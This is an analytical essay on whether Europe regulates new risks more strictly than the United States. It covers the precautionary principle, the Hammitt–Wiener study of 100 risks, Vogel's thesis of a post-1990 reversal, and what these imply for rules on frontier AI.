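# Is European precaution really stricter? Evidence from past technologies for frontier AI rules

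## What precaution means, and why Europe is thought to be stricter

Many lawyers, officials and business people believe that Europe regulates new technologies before the science is settled, while the United States waits for evidence of harm. The approach attributed to Europe is called the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before scientists have proven it. Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, said in 1999 that Americans allow a product if nobody has proven a risk, whereas in the EU "something should not be authorized if there is a chance of risk". Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, quotes the remark as typical of the conventional wisdom, which he thinks rests on a few very visible examples and some changes in legal language.

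The examples came from transatlantic disputes around the turn of the century. The EU restricted beef from hormone-treated cattle and genetically modified foods, and it pressed for early action on climate change, citing the precautionary principle each time. The United States challenged both restrictions at the World Trade Organization and left the Kyoto climate negotiations. In 2003 John Graham, who ran the White House office that reviews new regulations, told European regulators that he considered the principle a mythical concept, "perhaps like a unicorn". Morag-Levine (2014), in *The History of Precaution*, takes the remark as typical of the period. Even then, other examples pointed the other way. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, found the EU more cautious about hormones in beef and the United States more cautious about mad cow disease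 in donated blood.

The claim now turns up in arguments about artificial intelligence. In Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn’t Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation*, a 2025 column, the economist Raghuram Rajan relays a German businessman's complaint that European regulators are too scared of downside risks, and cites the EU's AI Act as an example. He argues that the Act imposes compliance costs on young firms before anyone knows what the technology can do, and writes that Europe's lack of a company comparable to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic "seems to speak for itself". But the American companies already led the field when the Act entered into force in August 2024, so the Act itself can hardly have caused the gap, though older European rules or habits may have held European firms back. Rajan also criticizes the United States, which he thinks regulates too little and too late.

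### Risk, uncertainty and the burden of proof

Regulators often use "risk" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean a harm whose likelihood and severity someone can estimate. They speak of "uncertainty" when the data do not allow an estimate. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) divides the routine for estimating risk, such as that of a chemical in food, into four steps. Scientists identify the agent that may do harm, work out how the effect grows with the dose, estimate how much people take in, and combine the results into a probability and a severity. They can proceed despite small gaps in knowledge, for instance by lowering the permitted daily intake by a safety factor, which they make larger where the data are poorer.

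The precautionary principle applies when this routine fails because scientists suspect a cause and effect that they cannot demonstrate, or have no data from which to extrapolate. The Commission holds that the decision then passes from scientists to politicians, since choosing an acceptable level of risk is "an eminently political responsibility". The boundary between routine and precautionary decisions is blurry, however, because full scientific certainty never exists, as Wiener objects, and every regulatory decision is to some degree made under uncertainty.

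Laws also differ in when they apply. An ex ante rule is a duty that applies before a product is sold or a harm occurs, such as a licence or a compulsory test. Under liability, the seller can sell the product first but must pay damages if someone is hurt and can show that the product caused it. Regulators then don't have to guess in advance which products are dangerous, and the prospect of damages gives firms a reason to take care. But victims often lack the evidence they need. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) makes this complaint central to its case for precaution. Liability also works badly when an effect takes ten or twenty years to appear, because by then nobody can undo the exposure.

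When evidence is missing, whether a product can be sold depends on who bears the burden of proof. It stays off the market if the producer must show that it is safe, but stays on sale if the authority must show that it is dangerous. Lamy's description of Europe on this point is wrong as a general statement of the law. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Commission's policy, European consumers and their associations must in most cases demonstrate the danger of a product that is already on sale. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions because they need approval first. The Commission considered shifting the burden to producers as a general rule, but left the question to be decided case by case.

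### A weak form and a strong form

Wiener cites a catalogue of 19 versions of the principle. Most of the argument concerns two.

The weak form appears in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When a country faces serious or irreversible damage to the environment, its government may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective measures to prevent it. The government can still object that a measure costs too much or that the threat is not serious, and the burden of proof does not shift. The United States at first resisted a precautionary clause in the UN climate treaty of the same year and then, Wiener reports, had the phrase "cost-effective" added to it. Wiener finds the weak form unobjectionable but of little help, since it leaves open what a government should do.

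The strong form bars an activity until its proponent shows that it is safe. Its best-known source is an American statement, agreed in January 1998 by 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and officials from the United States, Canada and Europe at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm, even if some causal links are not fully established, and added that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The statement does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, and does not mention cost. The organisers' announcement went a little further, insisting that those responsible for an activity vouch that it is harmless.

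How strong this is depends on the standard of proof, which the statement leaves open. A producer can often show that a risk is acceptably small, but nobody can show that there will be no harm at all. Wiener points out that requiring proof of no harm would rule out medicine, manufacturing and even precautionary regulation. Critics have built this difficulty into a larger case against the principle's logic.

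Cornflour from genetically modified maize shows how far apart the two forms are. In 1997 and 1998 Monsanto and other companies notified the Commission that they would sell such products under a simplified procedure, open to new foods that were "substantially equivalent" to existing ones. British food assessors had already accepted the equivalence. In 2000 an Italian scientific institute found residues of the protein that the inserted gene produces. The institute saw no risk to health, but Italian scientific bodies gave differing opinions, and in August the government suspended the trade as a precaution. (The facts are in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-236/01* (2003), a press summary of the case that followed.)

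Under the weak form, the flour probably stays on sale. The institute that found the residues saw no serious threat in them, so there is little reason to act despite uncertainty, and suspending sales has costs. Under the strong form, the flour is withdrawn. The companies had shown that it resembled ordinary flour, but not that it was safe, and disagreement among the scientists would count against the companies.

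### The principle in EU law

Under Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle", but the treaty does not define the principle (European Union, 2012). Article 191(3) requires the EU to take account of the available scientific data and the potential benefits and costs of acting or not acting, which puts the treaty closer to Rio than to Wingspread.

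The Commission's 2000 communication, written partly to answer the charge that precaution was disguised protectionism, extended the principle to human, animal and plant health. Under it, whether to act is a political choice, and the options include doing nothing, funding research and informing the public. Any measure officials impose must meet the same conditions as other risk regulation. It must be proportionate, meaning that it fits the chosen level of protection and does not aim for zero risk. Officials should consider milder options such as exposure limits or tighter controls, but may impose a total ban where nothing else will work. The measure must also treat comparable cases alike, be consistent with earlier measures, and follow an examination of costs and benefits in which health counts for more than money. Officials have to review it as new data arrive, but its duration depends on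 scientific progress, not a fixed expiry date, so a provisional restriction can last a long time where research is slow.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on how much evidence precaution needs in the Italian flour case, *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia SpA and Others v Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2003). It held that a country may not restrict a food on "a purely hypothetical approach to risk". The country needs a risk assessment as complete as the circumstances allow, with specific evidence of a specific danger. It need not wait until the danger is fully apparent, and it may act even if gaps in the data make a full assessment impossible. The burden of proof therefore fell on Italy, but the Court made it light because the flour had gone through only a limited safety check and the suspension was temporary. The Court left it to the Italian court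 to decide whether the flour was substantially equivalent to ordinary flour.

European judges have sometimes asked for less evidence. In 2002 a lower EU court upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed. The EU had imposed the ban, against the advice of its own scientific committee on animal nutrition, for fear that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Wiener found the ruling confusing because the court required scientific backing for a precautionary measure but gave the authorities wide discretion over how much was enough.

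Morag-Levine distinguishes prescriptive precaution, which urges governments to act against uncertain risks, from permissive precaution, which allows them to act if they choose. The European cases are about permission, and the question in each is how far judges should defer to officials. She argues that the transatlantic divide lies in this deference, since courts in the common-law tradition expect to have the last word on whether a health risk justifies intervention, while continental courts are readier to leave that decision to officials. If she is right, European law can give governments more freedom to regulate without European rules always being stricter.

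### American precaution without the name

American drug law reversed the burden of proof in 1938, long before anyone spoke of a precautionary principle. After a poisonous medicine, an elixir of sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they could market it. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a drug was still approved automatically if the agency did not act on the application in time. Despite this weakness, the FDA's Frances Kelsey used the 1938 law in the early 1960s to refuse thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, where it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

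Congress did the same for food in 1958. Until then the FDA had to show that a food was unsafe. Afterwards the manufacturer of a new additive had to prove a "reasonable certainty" that it would do no harm, although additives already sanctioned or generally recognised as safe were exempt (EXTOXNET, *Food Additive Safety Laws*). The same law contained the Delaney Clause, which forbids the FDA to approve any additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Congress extended the clause to colourings in 1960. In 1987 a federal appeals court read it as "extraordinarily rigid", so the FDA must reject an additive that causes tumours in rats at any dose (Samuels 2025, *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause*). In one respect this is harsher than Wingspread, which lets the proponent try to prove safety.

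American courts also endorsed precautionary regulation in the 1970s. Wiener points to *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, under the Clean Air Act, and *TVA v. Hill*, under the Endangered Species Act. The Supreme Court pulled back in 1980, when it held in a case about workers' exposure to benzene that the workplace safety agency must demonstrate a "significant risk" before it regulates. Quantitative risk assessment then spread through the American agencies.

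The common claim that Europe is stricter has some basis. The United States has never adopted precaution as a general principle, and since 1980 its agencies have often had to produce evidence before regulating. But Congress has written precaution into particular statutes, some of them very strict. The EU has the principle in its treaty, yet for most products the authorities still bear the burden of proof.

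### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a model that counts today may not count in a year. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do different kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting contracts. The AI Act places extra safety duties on the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The case for precaution starts from the worst outcomes. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Over a third of respondents thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The three legal scholars accept that there is no scientific consensus on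 the probability, but argue that because human extinction would be irreversible, states have a duty under international law to act before the science is settled. Liability could not replace early action, because no one would survive extinction to bring a claim.

Whether this meets the tests above is open to dispute. A sceptic can say that extinction by AI is the kind of hypothetical risk that the Court of Justice refused to accept from a government. A supporter can answer that the Commission tells officials to consider even a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible. Rajan's case against early rules has little bearing on the question, because the errors he wants regulators to tolerate are chatbots that spread falsehoods or discriminate, which a developer can correct after release.

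### Stated rules and enforced rules

What a law requires may differ from what regulators enforce. In 1990, for example, the FDA ended the use of Red No. 3, a cherry-coloured dye, in cosmetics and skin products because of evidence that it caused cancer in male rats. The Delaney Clause applied to food as well, yet the dye remained legal in American sweets and cake frosting for another 35 years, until the FDA (2025) revoked the authorisation in response to a petition from consumer groups. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to change their recipes, and makers of medicines taken by mouth have until January 2028.

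The agency was in no hurry because it saw no danger. It maintains that the dye causes cancer in rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and that it acted only because the law required it to. Europe had restricted the dye to cocktail and candied cherries since the 1990s. So for about three decades Europe was stricter in practice, even though the United States had the stricter stated rule.

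Anyone who compares the two sides has to choose which of these to measure. Stated rules are much easier to collect. As Morag-Levine notes, the largest comparison so far, a study of 100 risks, scored the standards each side had adopted, not how they were implemented.

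## Relative precaution: a comparison of 100 risks from 1970 to 2004

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, studied 100 risks because they distrusted how earlier researchers had chosen their cases. Some had examined a single field, such as chemicals or workplace safety, and others a few well-known disputes, and many then drew conclusions about how a whole country regulates. Europe looks cautious in the case of hormones in beef and America in the case of blood donation, but researchers can't tell from either case how typical it is. A random sample lets them judge that. Wiener had argued two years earlier that the claim of a stricter Europe was exaggerated, so he had a position to defend, though two of his co-authors did the scoring.

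### Earliness and stringency

The researchers wanted to measure relative precaution, meaning which of two jurisdictions regulates a given risk earlier and more strictly. Wiener had already treated precaution as a matter of degree, so that a policy is more precautionary the earlier and more strictly it acts against an uncertain future harm. In a passage from the group's later book, quoted by Morag-Levine, he reasons that a government that acts earlier is less certain how the risk will turn out, and that one that acts more strictly prevents more of it.

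Hammitt and colleagues combine both components into one yearly score. For each year from 1970 to 2004, a risk scores +1 if the European rules are stricter, −1 if the American rules are stricter, and 0 if the two are equally strict or the researchers cannot tell. The score reflects earliness because a risk is scored every year. If the United States regulates something in 1980 and Europe adopts the same rule in 1990, the risk scores −1 in each of the ten years between.

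The score shows who was stricter in a given year but not who acted on weaker evidence, because the researchers did not try to establish when the evidence about each risk emerged. A country that waits for proof and then imposes a harsh ban scores the same as one that imposes the ban on suspicion. The popular claim about Europe is partly that it acts before proof, and the study tests that part only indirectly.

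### From 11,992 risks to 100

No one had a complete list of risks to sample from, so the team made one. They looked for every study of risk perception and every risk ranking published in the United States or Europe since 1970. They started with a few well-known works, including a 1987 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency, and followed their references. This gave them 403 lists from 252 sources, with 11,992 entries in all.

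They then removed entries about other parts of the world, which left 11,105. They also dropped entries that were too vague to match to a rule, such as "lifestyle", or that no government would regulate, such as a friend who does not appreciate a gift. Many of the remaining 10,869 entries were duplicates, such as "policework" and "being a policeman", and merging them left 2,878 distinct risks. The work took a postdoctoral researcher and six part-time assistants about a year.

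The team drew 100 of the 2,878 risks at random, with equal probability. The sample resembled the full list fairly well. It covered 17 of the team's 18 categories, which range from occupational hazards to war and terrorism, and missed only construction, the smallest. Transport was somewhat over-represented, at 13 per cent of the sample against 8 per cent of the list.

A random draw prevents researchers from picking the cases that suit them, but it can't correct a lopsided list. The draw also produced an odd mix of risks. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso 2014), a summary of the later book of that name, reprints most of the sample with its scores. The sample includes smoking, air pollution and nuclear weapons tests, but also sake, roller coasters, snowboarding, carpets and rodeo performers.

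### Whose laws count

The researchers compared whichever large jurisdiction on each side had acted first or most strictly. For the United States they used federal law, unless a state had regulated earlier or more strictly, or only states had regulated. For Europe they looked at EU law and then tried to find the strictest country, starting with Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands, which had a reputation for strict standards. "Europe" meant Western Europe, including countries outside the EU such as Norway and Iceland. They left out cities and other local governments.

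The comparison includes US state and European national laws because much regulation is made below the federal and EU levels. The body that became the EU also grew from six members in 1970 to 25 in 2004, so its law alone can't represent Europe over the whole period.

But a score built this way reflects the strictest jurisdictions on each side, and the typical citizen may live under weaker rules. For example, Fabry and Garbasso report that the United States banned ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as aerosol propellants in 1978. Sweden and Norway adopted bans at about the same time, while the United Kingdom, France and Italy did little. Comparing only the strictest jurisdictions would give something close to a tie. Yet American consumption of the two main CFCs fell by about 45 per cent between 1974 and 1985, while European consumption rose by 10 per cent. In a case like this, the method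 makes Europe look stricter than it was, because it scores the whole continent by two small countries. Counting California's rules can do the same for the United States. The team also could not check all 100 risks in every European country, so it probably missed some strict national laws, which would make Europe look laxer than its strictest countries were.

### How the scoring worked

Denise Kall and Zheng Zhou, two of Hammitt's co-authors, independently scored all 100 risks, using a file on each that contained statutes, regulations, court decisions and commentary. For each year they also gave a confidence weight from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (very high confidence). Where they disagreed, they discussed the case and agreed on a value. The weighted score is the original score multiplied by the confidence weight and rescaled to stay between −1 and +1, so doubtful judgements count for less. Hammitt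 and colleagues prefer the weighted scores but report both.

An invented risk, the fumes from a varnish remover, shows how this works over the 35 years.

| Years | Strictest rules in force | Score per year | Confidence | Sum, unweighted | Sum, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1977 | None on either side | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1978–1989 | California limits the solvent | −1 | 3 | −12 | −12 |
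| 1990–2001 | Sweden bans the product | +1 | 2 | +12 | +8 |
| 2002–2004 | A US federal ban matches Sweden's | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The unweighted sum is 0, so the average is 0, although the two sides differed in 24 of the 35 years. An average near zero can therefore mean that the two sides did not differ, or that each was stricter for a time. The weighted sum is −4, which divided by 35 gives −0.11. This small American lead exists only because the coders were surer about California's law than about Sweden's. Sweden's ban is much stricter than California's limit, but it counts for no more per year because the coders recorded only which side was stricter, not by how much.

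A weighted score combines how long one side was stricter with how confident the coders were. A risk on which Europe was stricter in all 35 years, with a confidence of 2 throughout, scores 0.67. This does not mean Europe was 67 per cent stricter.

### No overall leader

Averaged over all risks and years, the weighted score was 0.04, slightly toward Europe, and the unweighted score was −0.02, slightly toward the United States. Hammitt and colleagues tested whether these averages differed from zero by more than chance using the t-statistic, which divides an average by its likely sampling error. Values beyond about 2 in either direction usually count as significant. The t-statistic was 1.19 for the weighted average and −0.34 for the unweighted one. The weighted average's sampling error was therefore about 0.03, so its true value could plausibly lie between about −0.03 and 0.11. That range leaves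 room for a small European lead, but hardly for a large one on either side.

The United States led on 36 risks and Europe on 31, according to the list that Fabry and Garbasso reprint. Another 21 were equal, and the researchers found no information on the remaining 12. The weighted average still leans toward Europe because Europe's leads lasted longer or were more certain. The American leads average about 0.25, and the 30 European leads named in the list average about 0.39.

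The individual scores don't suggest any general attitude to danger. Europe's largest lead in precaution is on drinking and driving (0.83), and the largest American lead is on sake (−0.67). Europe was stricter about genetic engineering, sea level rise and formaldehyde at work, while the United States was stricter about smoking, smog, food colouring and the side effects of vaccines.

Grouping the risks by type changes little. On the weighted scores, Europe was ahead in ten categories containing 68 risks, and the United States in five containing 29. The only statistically significant leads were American: alcohol, tobacco and other drugs, which scored −0.56 but contained just three risks, and recreation, at −0.13. On the unweighted scores, the United States also had a significant lead in pollution, at −0.50. The recreation result was significant at the lenient 10 per cent level, which one or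 two of so many categories would pass by chance.

### A small shift toward Europe after 1990

Hammitt and colleagues also found a shift toward greater European precaution. Between 1970–1974 and 2000–2004, the average score rose by 0.06 with weighting and by 0.12 without it. Almost all of the change came after about 1990, and Europe's lead was still less than 0.1 in 2004.

A risk that switches from −1 (clear American leadership) to +1 (clear European leadership) changes by two points, so three such switches among 100 risks raise the average by 0.06. The weighted shift is therefore as large as if three of the 100 risks had switched and the other 97 had stayed the same. The unweighted shift is equivalent to six switches.

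On the unweighted scores, 35 of the 100 risks moved in one direction, 21 toward greater relative precaution in Europe and 14 toward greater relative precaution in the United States, so the changes partly cancelled out. For another 20 risks, the same side was more precautionary throughout, Europe in 11 cases and the United States in nine. The two sides scored equal throughout on 33 risks, including the 12 without information. The remaining 12 risks oscillated or followed another complex pattern.

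| Who was stricter, from start to end | Risks | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, then Europe | 9 | +1 | +9 |
| United States, then equal | 7 | +1 | +7 |
| United States, then Europe | 5 | +2 | +10 |
| Equal, then United States | 11 | −1 | −11 |
| Europe, then equal | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Europe, then United States | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| All 35 | 35 | | +11 |

Eleven points over 100 risks average 0.11 per risk, close to the 0.12 from the five-year averages. A split of 21 to 14 is not very lopsided, since tossing a coin to decide the direction for each of the 35 risks would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten.

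To test the timing, the researchers compared 1989 with 1970 and 2004. They found no significant change between 1970 and 1989, with t-statistics of 0.32 on the weighted scores and 0.33 on the unweighted. Between 1989 and 2004 the t-statistics were 1.46 and 1.71, and only the unweighted result was significant at the 10 per cent level. They concluded that there was "suggestive evidence of a slight trend".

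They also thought that these tests probably exaggerate the certainty of the trend, which is debatable. The tests treat the scores in the two years as independent, although the same 100 risks appear in both and most barely change. Comparing each risk with itself cancels out much of the variation between risks, so tests that don't do this are too cautious. Coding errors shared by several related risks would have the opposite effect. A paired comparison using the figures in the table, with the 12 oscillating risks counted as unchanged, gives a t-statistic of about 1.5 for the whole period. The shift may well be real, but the sample is too small to establish it.

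The shift was largest for risks to ecosystems. The weighted average rose by 0.19 for the 45 risks in this group, compared with 0.07 for risks to health and 0.05 for risks to safety, though many risks belong to more than one group. People who followed environmental disputes might therefore easily have overestimated the change in other areas of regulation.

### Ties and missing information

The coders recorded a tie whenever they could not decide, which pulls the averages toward zero and hides real differences. For example, the EU set a lower limit on ozone in outdoor air than the United States did, but allowed 26 breaches a year, while the United States allowed one. Which rule is stricter depends on how ozone levels vary over the year, and without that data the coders recorded a tie. They did the same when one side used a tax and the other a direct limit, and when a risk was too broad to compare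 in every aspect.

Leaving out the 12 risks without information barely changes the results: over the other 88, the weighted average stays between 0.04 and 0.05, and the shift rises only from 0.06 to about 0.07. But nobody knows how many of the other ties hide a difference, so the finding that equality was the most common pattern is weaker than the finding that neither side led overall. Undetected differences would change the second finding only if they favoured one side.

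Hammitt and colleagues point out that missing information about Europe could make the later shift toward European precaution look larger than it was. The team worked in the United States, mostly in English, with some help from Europeans studying at Duke. Old European rules were the hardest to find, since recent laws are online and those of the 1970s often are not. Missing those rules would make the United States look stricter relative to Europe in the early years than it was. The confidence weights correct for some of this, which may be one reason the weighted shift is only half as large as the unweighted one.

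When the two coders had good information on an American rule and suspected that a European one existed but couldn't find it, one usually recorded a tie and the other an American lead. Over the whole period, their averages differed by 0.10 on the weighted scores and 0.11 on the unweighted. Both differences are larger than the overall average of 0.04 and the weighted shift of 0.06, so the choice of coder could decide which side appears to lead. The choice matters less for the trend, because both coders' scores changed little until about 1990 and rose slightly after that. The agreed scores were closer to those of the coder who was more favourable to Europe.

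### Which risks are on the list, and how much each counts

Of the 11,105 entries that concerned the United States or Europe, 70 per cent were about the United States alone and 15 per cent about Europe alone. Most came from academic work on how people perceive risk. Americans are likely to have regulated the risks that worried them, so the list probably favours the United States in a comparison of precaution, and it may omit risks that worried only Europeans. Hammitt and colleagues could not tell whether the imbalance came from easier access to American sources, more American research, or a wider range of American worries. Merging duplicates reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a risk nobody listed in English could not be selected.

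The study also weights every risk equally, whether it kills thousands of people or almost nobody. Sake's score of −0.67 moves the average toward the United States twice as far as air pollution's score of −0.33. Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge that the study could not detect whether one side was stricter about grave dangers and the other about trivial ones.

It is hard to say which side weighting the risks by importance would favour. The political scientist David Vogel, who argues that Europe overtook the United States around 1990, suspects it would show a larger shift. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, reply that tobacco and fine particles in the air probably do the most harm of all the risks that they or Vogel have studied, and that the United States has been stricter on both since 1990. They concede that climate change points the other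 way. They add that the 5 or 6 per cent of risks trending toward Europe would have to be many times more important than all the rest to confirm Vogel's suspicion. This second argument is weak, because a risk whose score never moves adds nothing to a trend, however important it is. The test is whether the 21 risks that moved toward Europe were more serious than the 14 that moved the other way, and no one has published that calculation.

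Overlapping entries have a similar effect, because the same laws effectively count several times. Four of the 100 entries concern genetic engineering in slightly different words, and all score 0.29. Three concern amusement parks, and all score −0.26. Counting genetic engineering once would lower the weighted average only from about 0.04 to 0.03. The trend is more sensitive to overlap. Four entries that moved together from 0 to +1 would raise the unweighted average by 0.04, a third of the shift.

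### Texts without enforcement

The coders dated each rule from its enactment and did not examine when it took effect, whether firms complied, or whether anyone was better protected. Hammitt and colleagues say that they lacked the time to study these questions for 100 risks, and that if one side habitually wrote stricter rules but enforced them less, the scores would reflect only the wording of the rules.

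Such a gap could distort the result in either direction. Scoring the texts would rate the United States as stricter on the dye Red No. 3, although Europe was stricter in practice, and food colouring is one of the sampled risks on which the United States leads. For fishing, the texts could overstate European precaution. Fabry and Garbasso report that, despite the precautionary principle in the treaty, the EU allowed too many boats and ignored scientific advice in its fisheries policy, and that overfishing followed. Only a study of enforcement across the whole sample could show which kind of gap is more common.

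### Later versions and the end date

The same group, with Brendon Swedlow as first author, published further versions of the study in a journal in 2009 and in the 2011 book *The Reality of Precaution*. These used the same method of drawing 100 risks from the 2,878 and covered the same period. According to Wiener and colleagues, the net shift toward greater European strictness was equivalent to about five risks in a hundred switching sides and was not statistically significant. Equal strictness was again the most common pattern, now out of 12. The book also contains about a dozen case studies that cover enforcement and politics in more depth, but the group accepts that they can't support general conclusions because the cases weren't chosen at random.

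The researchers then began studying a representative sample of 30 risks in more detail. Swedlow, Erdal and colleagues report in *Constructing a Collaborative Research Platform* that the project has grown to include China, with pilot studies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. They have started to rank the risks by size and by how much effort governments put into regulating them, which would help with the problem of weighting all risks equally.

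The scores stop in 2004. This does not bias the result for the years they cover, but it makes the study a poor guide to the present if the balance kept shifting. The shift toward Europe had been under way for about 14 years and had not visibly ended. REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, came only in 2007, so a later end date might well show a larger European lead. New American laws could have offset it, but checking that would require a new round of scoring. The same yearly scoring would work for laws on AI. Among the sampled risks that Fabry and Garbasso list, the nearest to AI is "social/ethical/cultural impacts of technology", one of the 12 for which the researchers found no rules on either side.

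## Did Europe overtake the United States after 1990?

In the random sample of 100 risks, the balance moved only slightly toward Europe after 1990. But David Vogel thinks Europe and the United States changed places. He argued this in his 2012 book, *The Politics of Precaution*, and summarised it in a short article of the same title in The Regulatory Review.

### Vogel's argument

Vogel claims that between 1960 and 1990, American health, safety and environmental standards were likely to be stricter than those of the EU or its member countries. Since about 1990, he claims, EU standards have been likely to be stricter than American federal ones, and in many cases the federal government has issued no standard.

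He then offers three causes. The first is that the European public has been alarmed about risks more often, and more intensely, than the American public. The second is political support for regulation. Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush, both Republicans, presided over large expansions of environmental law, but Republicans in Congress have strongly opposed such rules since the mid-1990s. European conservatives often supported them, and EU leaders treated strict standards as part of building the single market. The third is how officials judge proposed rules. Vogel thinks that American procedures came to concentrate on preventing false alarms, where regulators restrict something safe, and European ones on preventing missed harms, where they permit something dangerous.

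Vogel's *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States* (2003) had already collected much of the evidence for the early American lead. After Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, new medicines reached Americans late. Companies introduced nearly four times as many new medicines in Britain as in the United States during the 1960s, and 13 of 14 significant drugs that US government auditors tracked went on sale in Europe years earlier. American limits on car exhaust were consistently stricter than the EU's in the 1970s and 1980s. But a 1985 study that Vogel cites found that the United States, Britain, France and West Germany had "compiled similar records" in controlling suspected carcinogens, although the United States usually acted first.

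In 2003 Vogel dated the reversal to the mid-1980s, but by 2012 he had moved it to about 1990, so the date is less firm than the book suggests. He also compares Brussels with Washington, and notes that California and other states have copied many EU rules since federal regulation stalled. The 100-risk study compared the strictest jurisdictions on each side, so a Californian rule that matches the EU's counts as a tie in that study but as a European lead for Vogel. Vogel and the study therefore differ partly over what counts as "the United States".

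### Spray cans and beef hormones

In the mid-1970s scientists suspected that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, but they were unsure of the cause and the scale. Congress decided in 1977 that a "reasonable expectation" of harm was enough to justify restrictions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already moved against CFCs in non-essential sprays, affecting household products worth nearly $3 billion. Within three years almost the whole American aerosol market had switched to other technologies. The European Community, the EU's forerunner, at first refused to act. In 1980, under American pressure, it agreed to a 30 per cent cut from 1976 levels by 1981. Nigel Haigh, a British expert on environmental policy whom Vogel quotes, believed that officials chose this figure because industry could reach it without much difficulty.

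Europe was stricter than the United States on growth hormones for beef cattle. Wiener and Rogers trace the dispute to the 1970s, when people suspected that the illegal use of a synthetic hormone in veal had caused hormonal disorders in European adolescents. Veal sales fell, and the European Community passed its first ban in 1981. It then commissioned a scientific inquiry into five other hormones, which found that three posed no risk to health and that there were no data on the other two. Studies in 1984 and 1985 found no significant risk from those two. Ministers banned all five anyway in 1985. Frans Andriessen, the agriculture commissioner, explained that scientific advice "is important, but it is not decisive".

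The American government replied that a bowl of split pea soup contains more than nine times as much natural oestrogen as a portion of beef from a treated steer. But the hormones cause cancer in animals at high doses, and toxicologists could not determine their effects at low doses. The World Trade Organization ruled against the ban in 1997 and on appeal in 1998. According to *Transatlantic Patterns of Risk Regulation* (2017), a report by the International Risk Governance Council, the ban failed because the EU had not based it on a risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, accepting American tariffs until a 2009 agreement opened its market to some American beef raised without the hormones.

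Both cases support Vogel's account of which side was stricter. However, the hormone ban does not fit his later date of 1990 well, because ministers adopted it in 1985. Besides protecting health, Community officials wanted to stop member states from setting different rules, which would have distorted the single market.

### Cases that went the other way

The case studies in *The Reality of Precaution*, the 2011 book by Wiener's group, support Vogel's conclusion that Europe became stricter on genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change. But they also found that the United States became stricter on mad cow disease in beef and blood, fine particles in the air, tobacco and terrorism. Both books found that Europe and the United States converged on the approval of new drugs. According to Wiener and colleagues, the books reached the same conclusion on every risk they both examined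 except mad cow disease.

In 2003 Vogel listed the American rules on blood donors among the areas where the United States was still stricter, but his book leaves them out on the grounds that it covers only important risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues call this limit arbitrary, since farms, feed makers, blood banks and hospitals are all businesses. They also re-examined their random sample of 100 risks and judged that business caused at least 80 of them, directly or indirectly. Only five of the 80, or 6 per cent, showed a complete reversal from American to European leadership.

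This reply understates the evidence for Vogel's view because its 6 per cent figure counts only complete reversals. A risk that went from an American lead to a tie, or from a tie to a European lead, also fits the idea of a general shift. In the first version of the study, 21 risks moved toward Europe in one of these ways and 14 moved toward the United States. That is still far from the wholesale change Vogel describes.

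### Mad cow disease

Mad cow disease is the hardest case for the theory that one continent is more cautious than the other, because the stricter side depended on whether the rule concerned imports, feed or blood. The disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), destroys the brains of cattle. It appeared in Britain in the mid-1980s and spread through feed that contained the remains of infected animals. The following dates come from Wiener and Rogers and from IRGC.

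| Measure | Britain and the EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on cattle remains in cattle feed | Britain 1988, EU 1994 | 1997, after a voluntary ban from 1990 |
| Ban on British cattle and beef | EU 1996, lifted by 1999 | From 1989, still in force in 2017 |
| Tests at slaughter | All cattle over 30 months from 2001, optional for countries from 2013 | About 40,000 animals a year, mainly those with symptoms |
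| Limits on blood donors who had lived in Britain | Some countries from 2000 | 1999, tightened in 2002 |

For years the British government insisted that BSE posed no risk to people, because it believed the disease came from scrapie, a sheep disease that had been common in Britain for two centuries without harming anyone. Scientists had always said they could not rule out a link to Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. The epidemic in cattle peaked in January 1993 at about 1,000 new cases a week. Several countries, including France and West Germany, had banned British beef in early 1990 but soon agreed to drop the bans in return for tighter EU rules.

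On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that young people had developed a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, possibly from eating beef. The European Commission stopped all British beef exports a week later. By May 2015 doctors had diagnosed the variant in 228 people, 177 of them in Britain. The United States had already banned British cattle and some cattle products in 1989, before it had any cases of BSE (mad cow disease). In 1991 it extended the ban to meat from every country with BSE.

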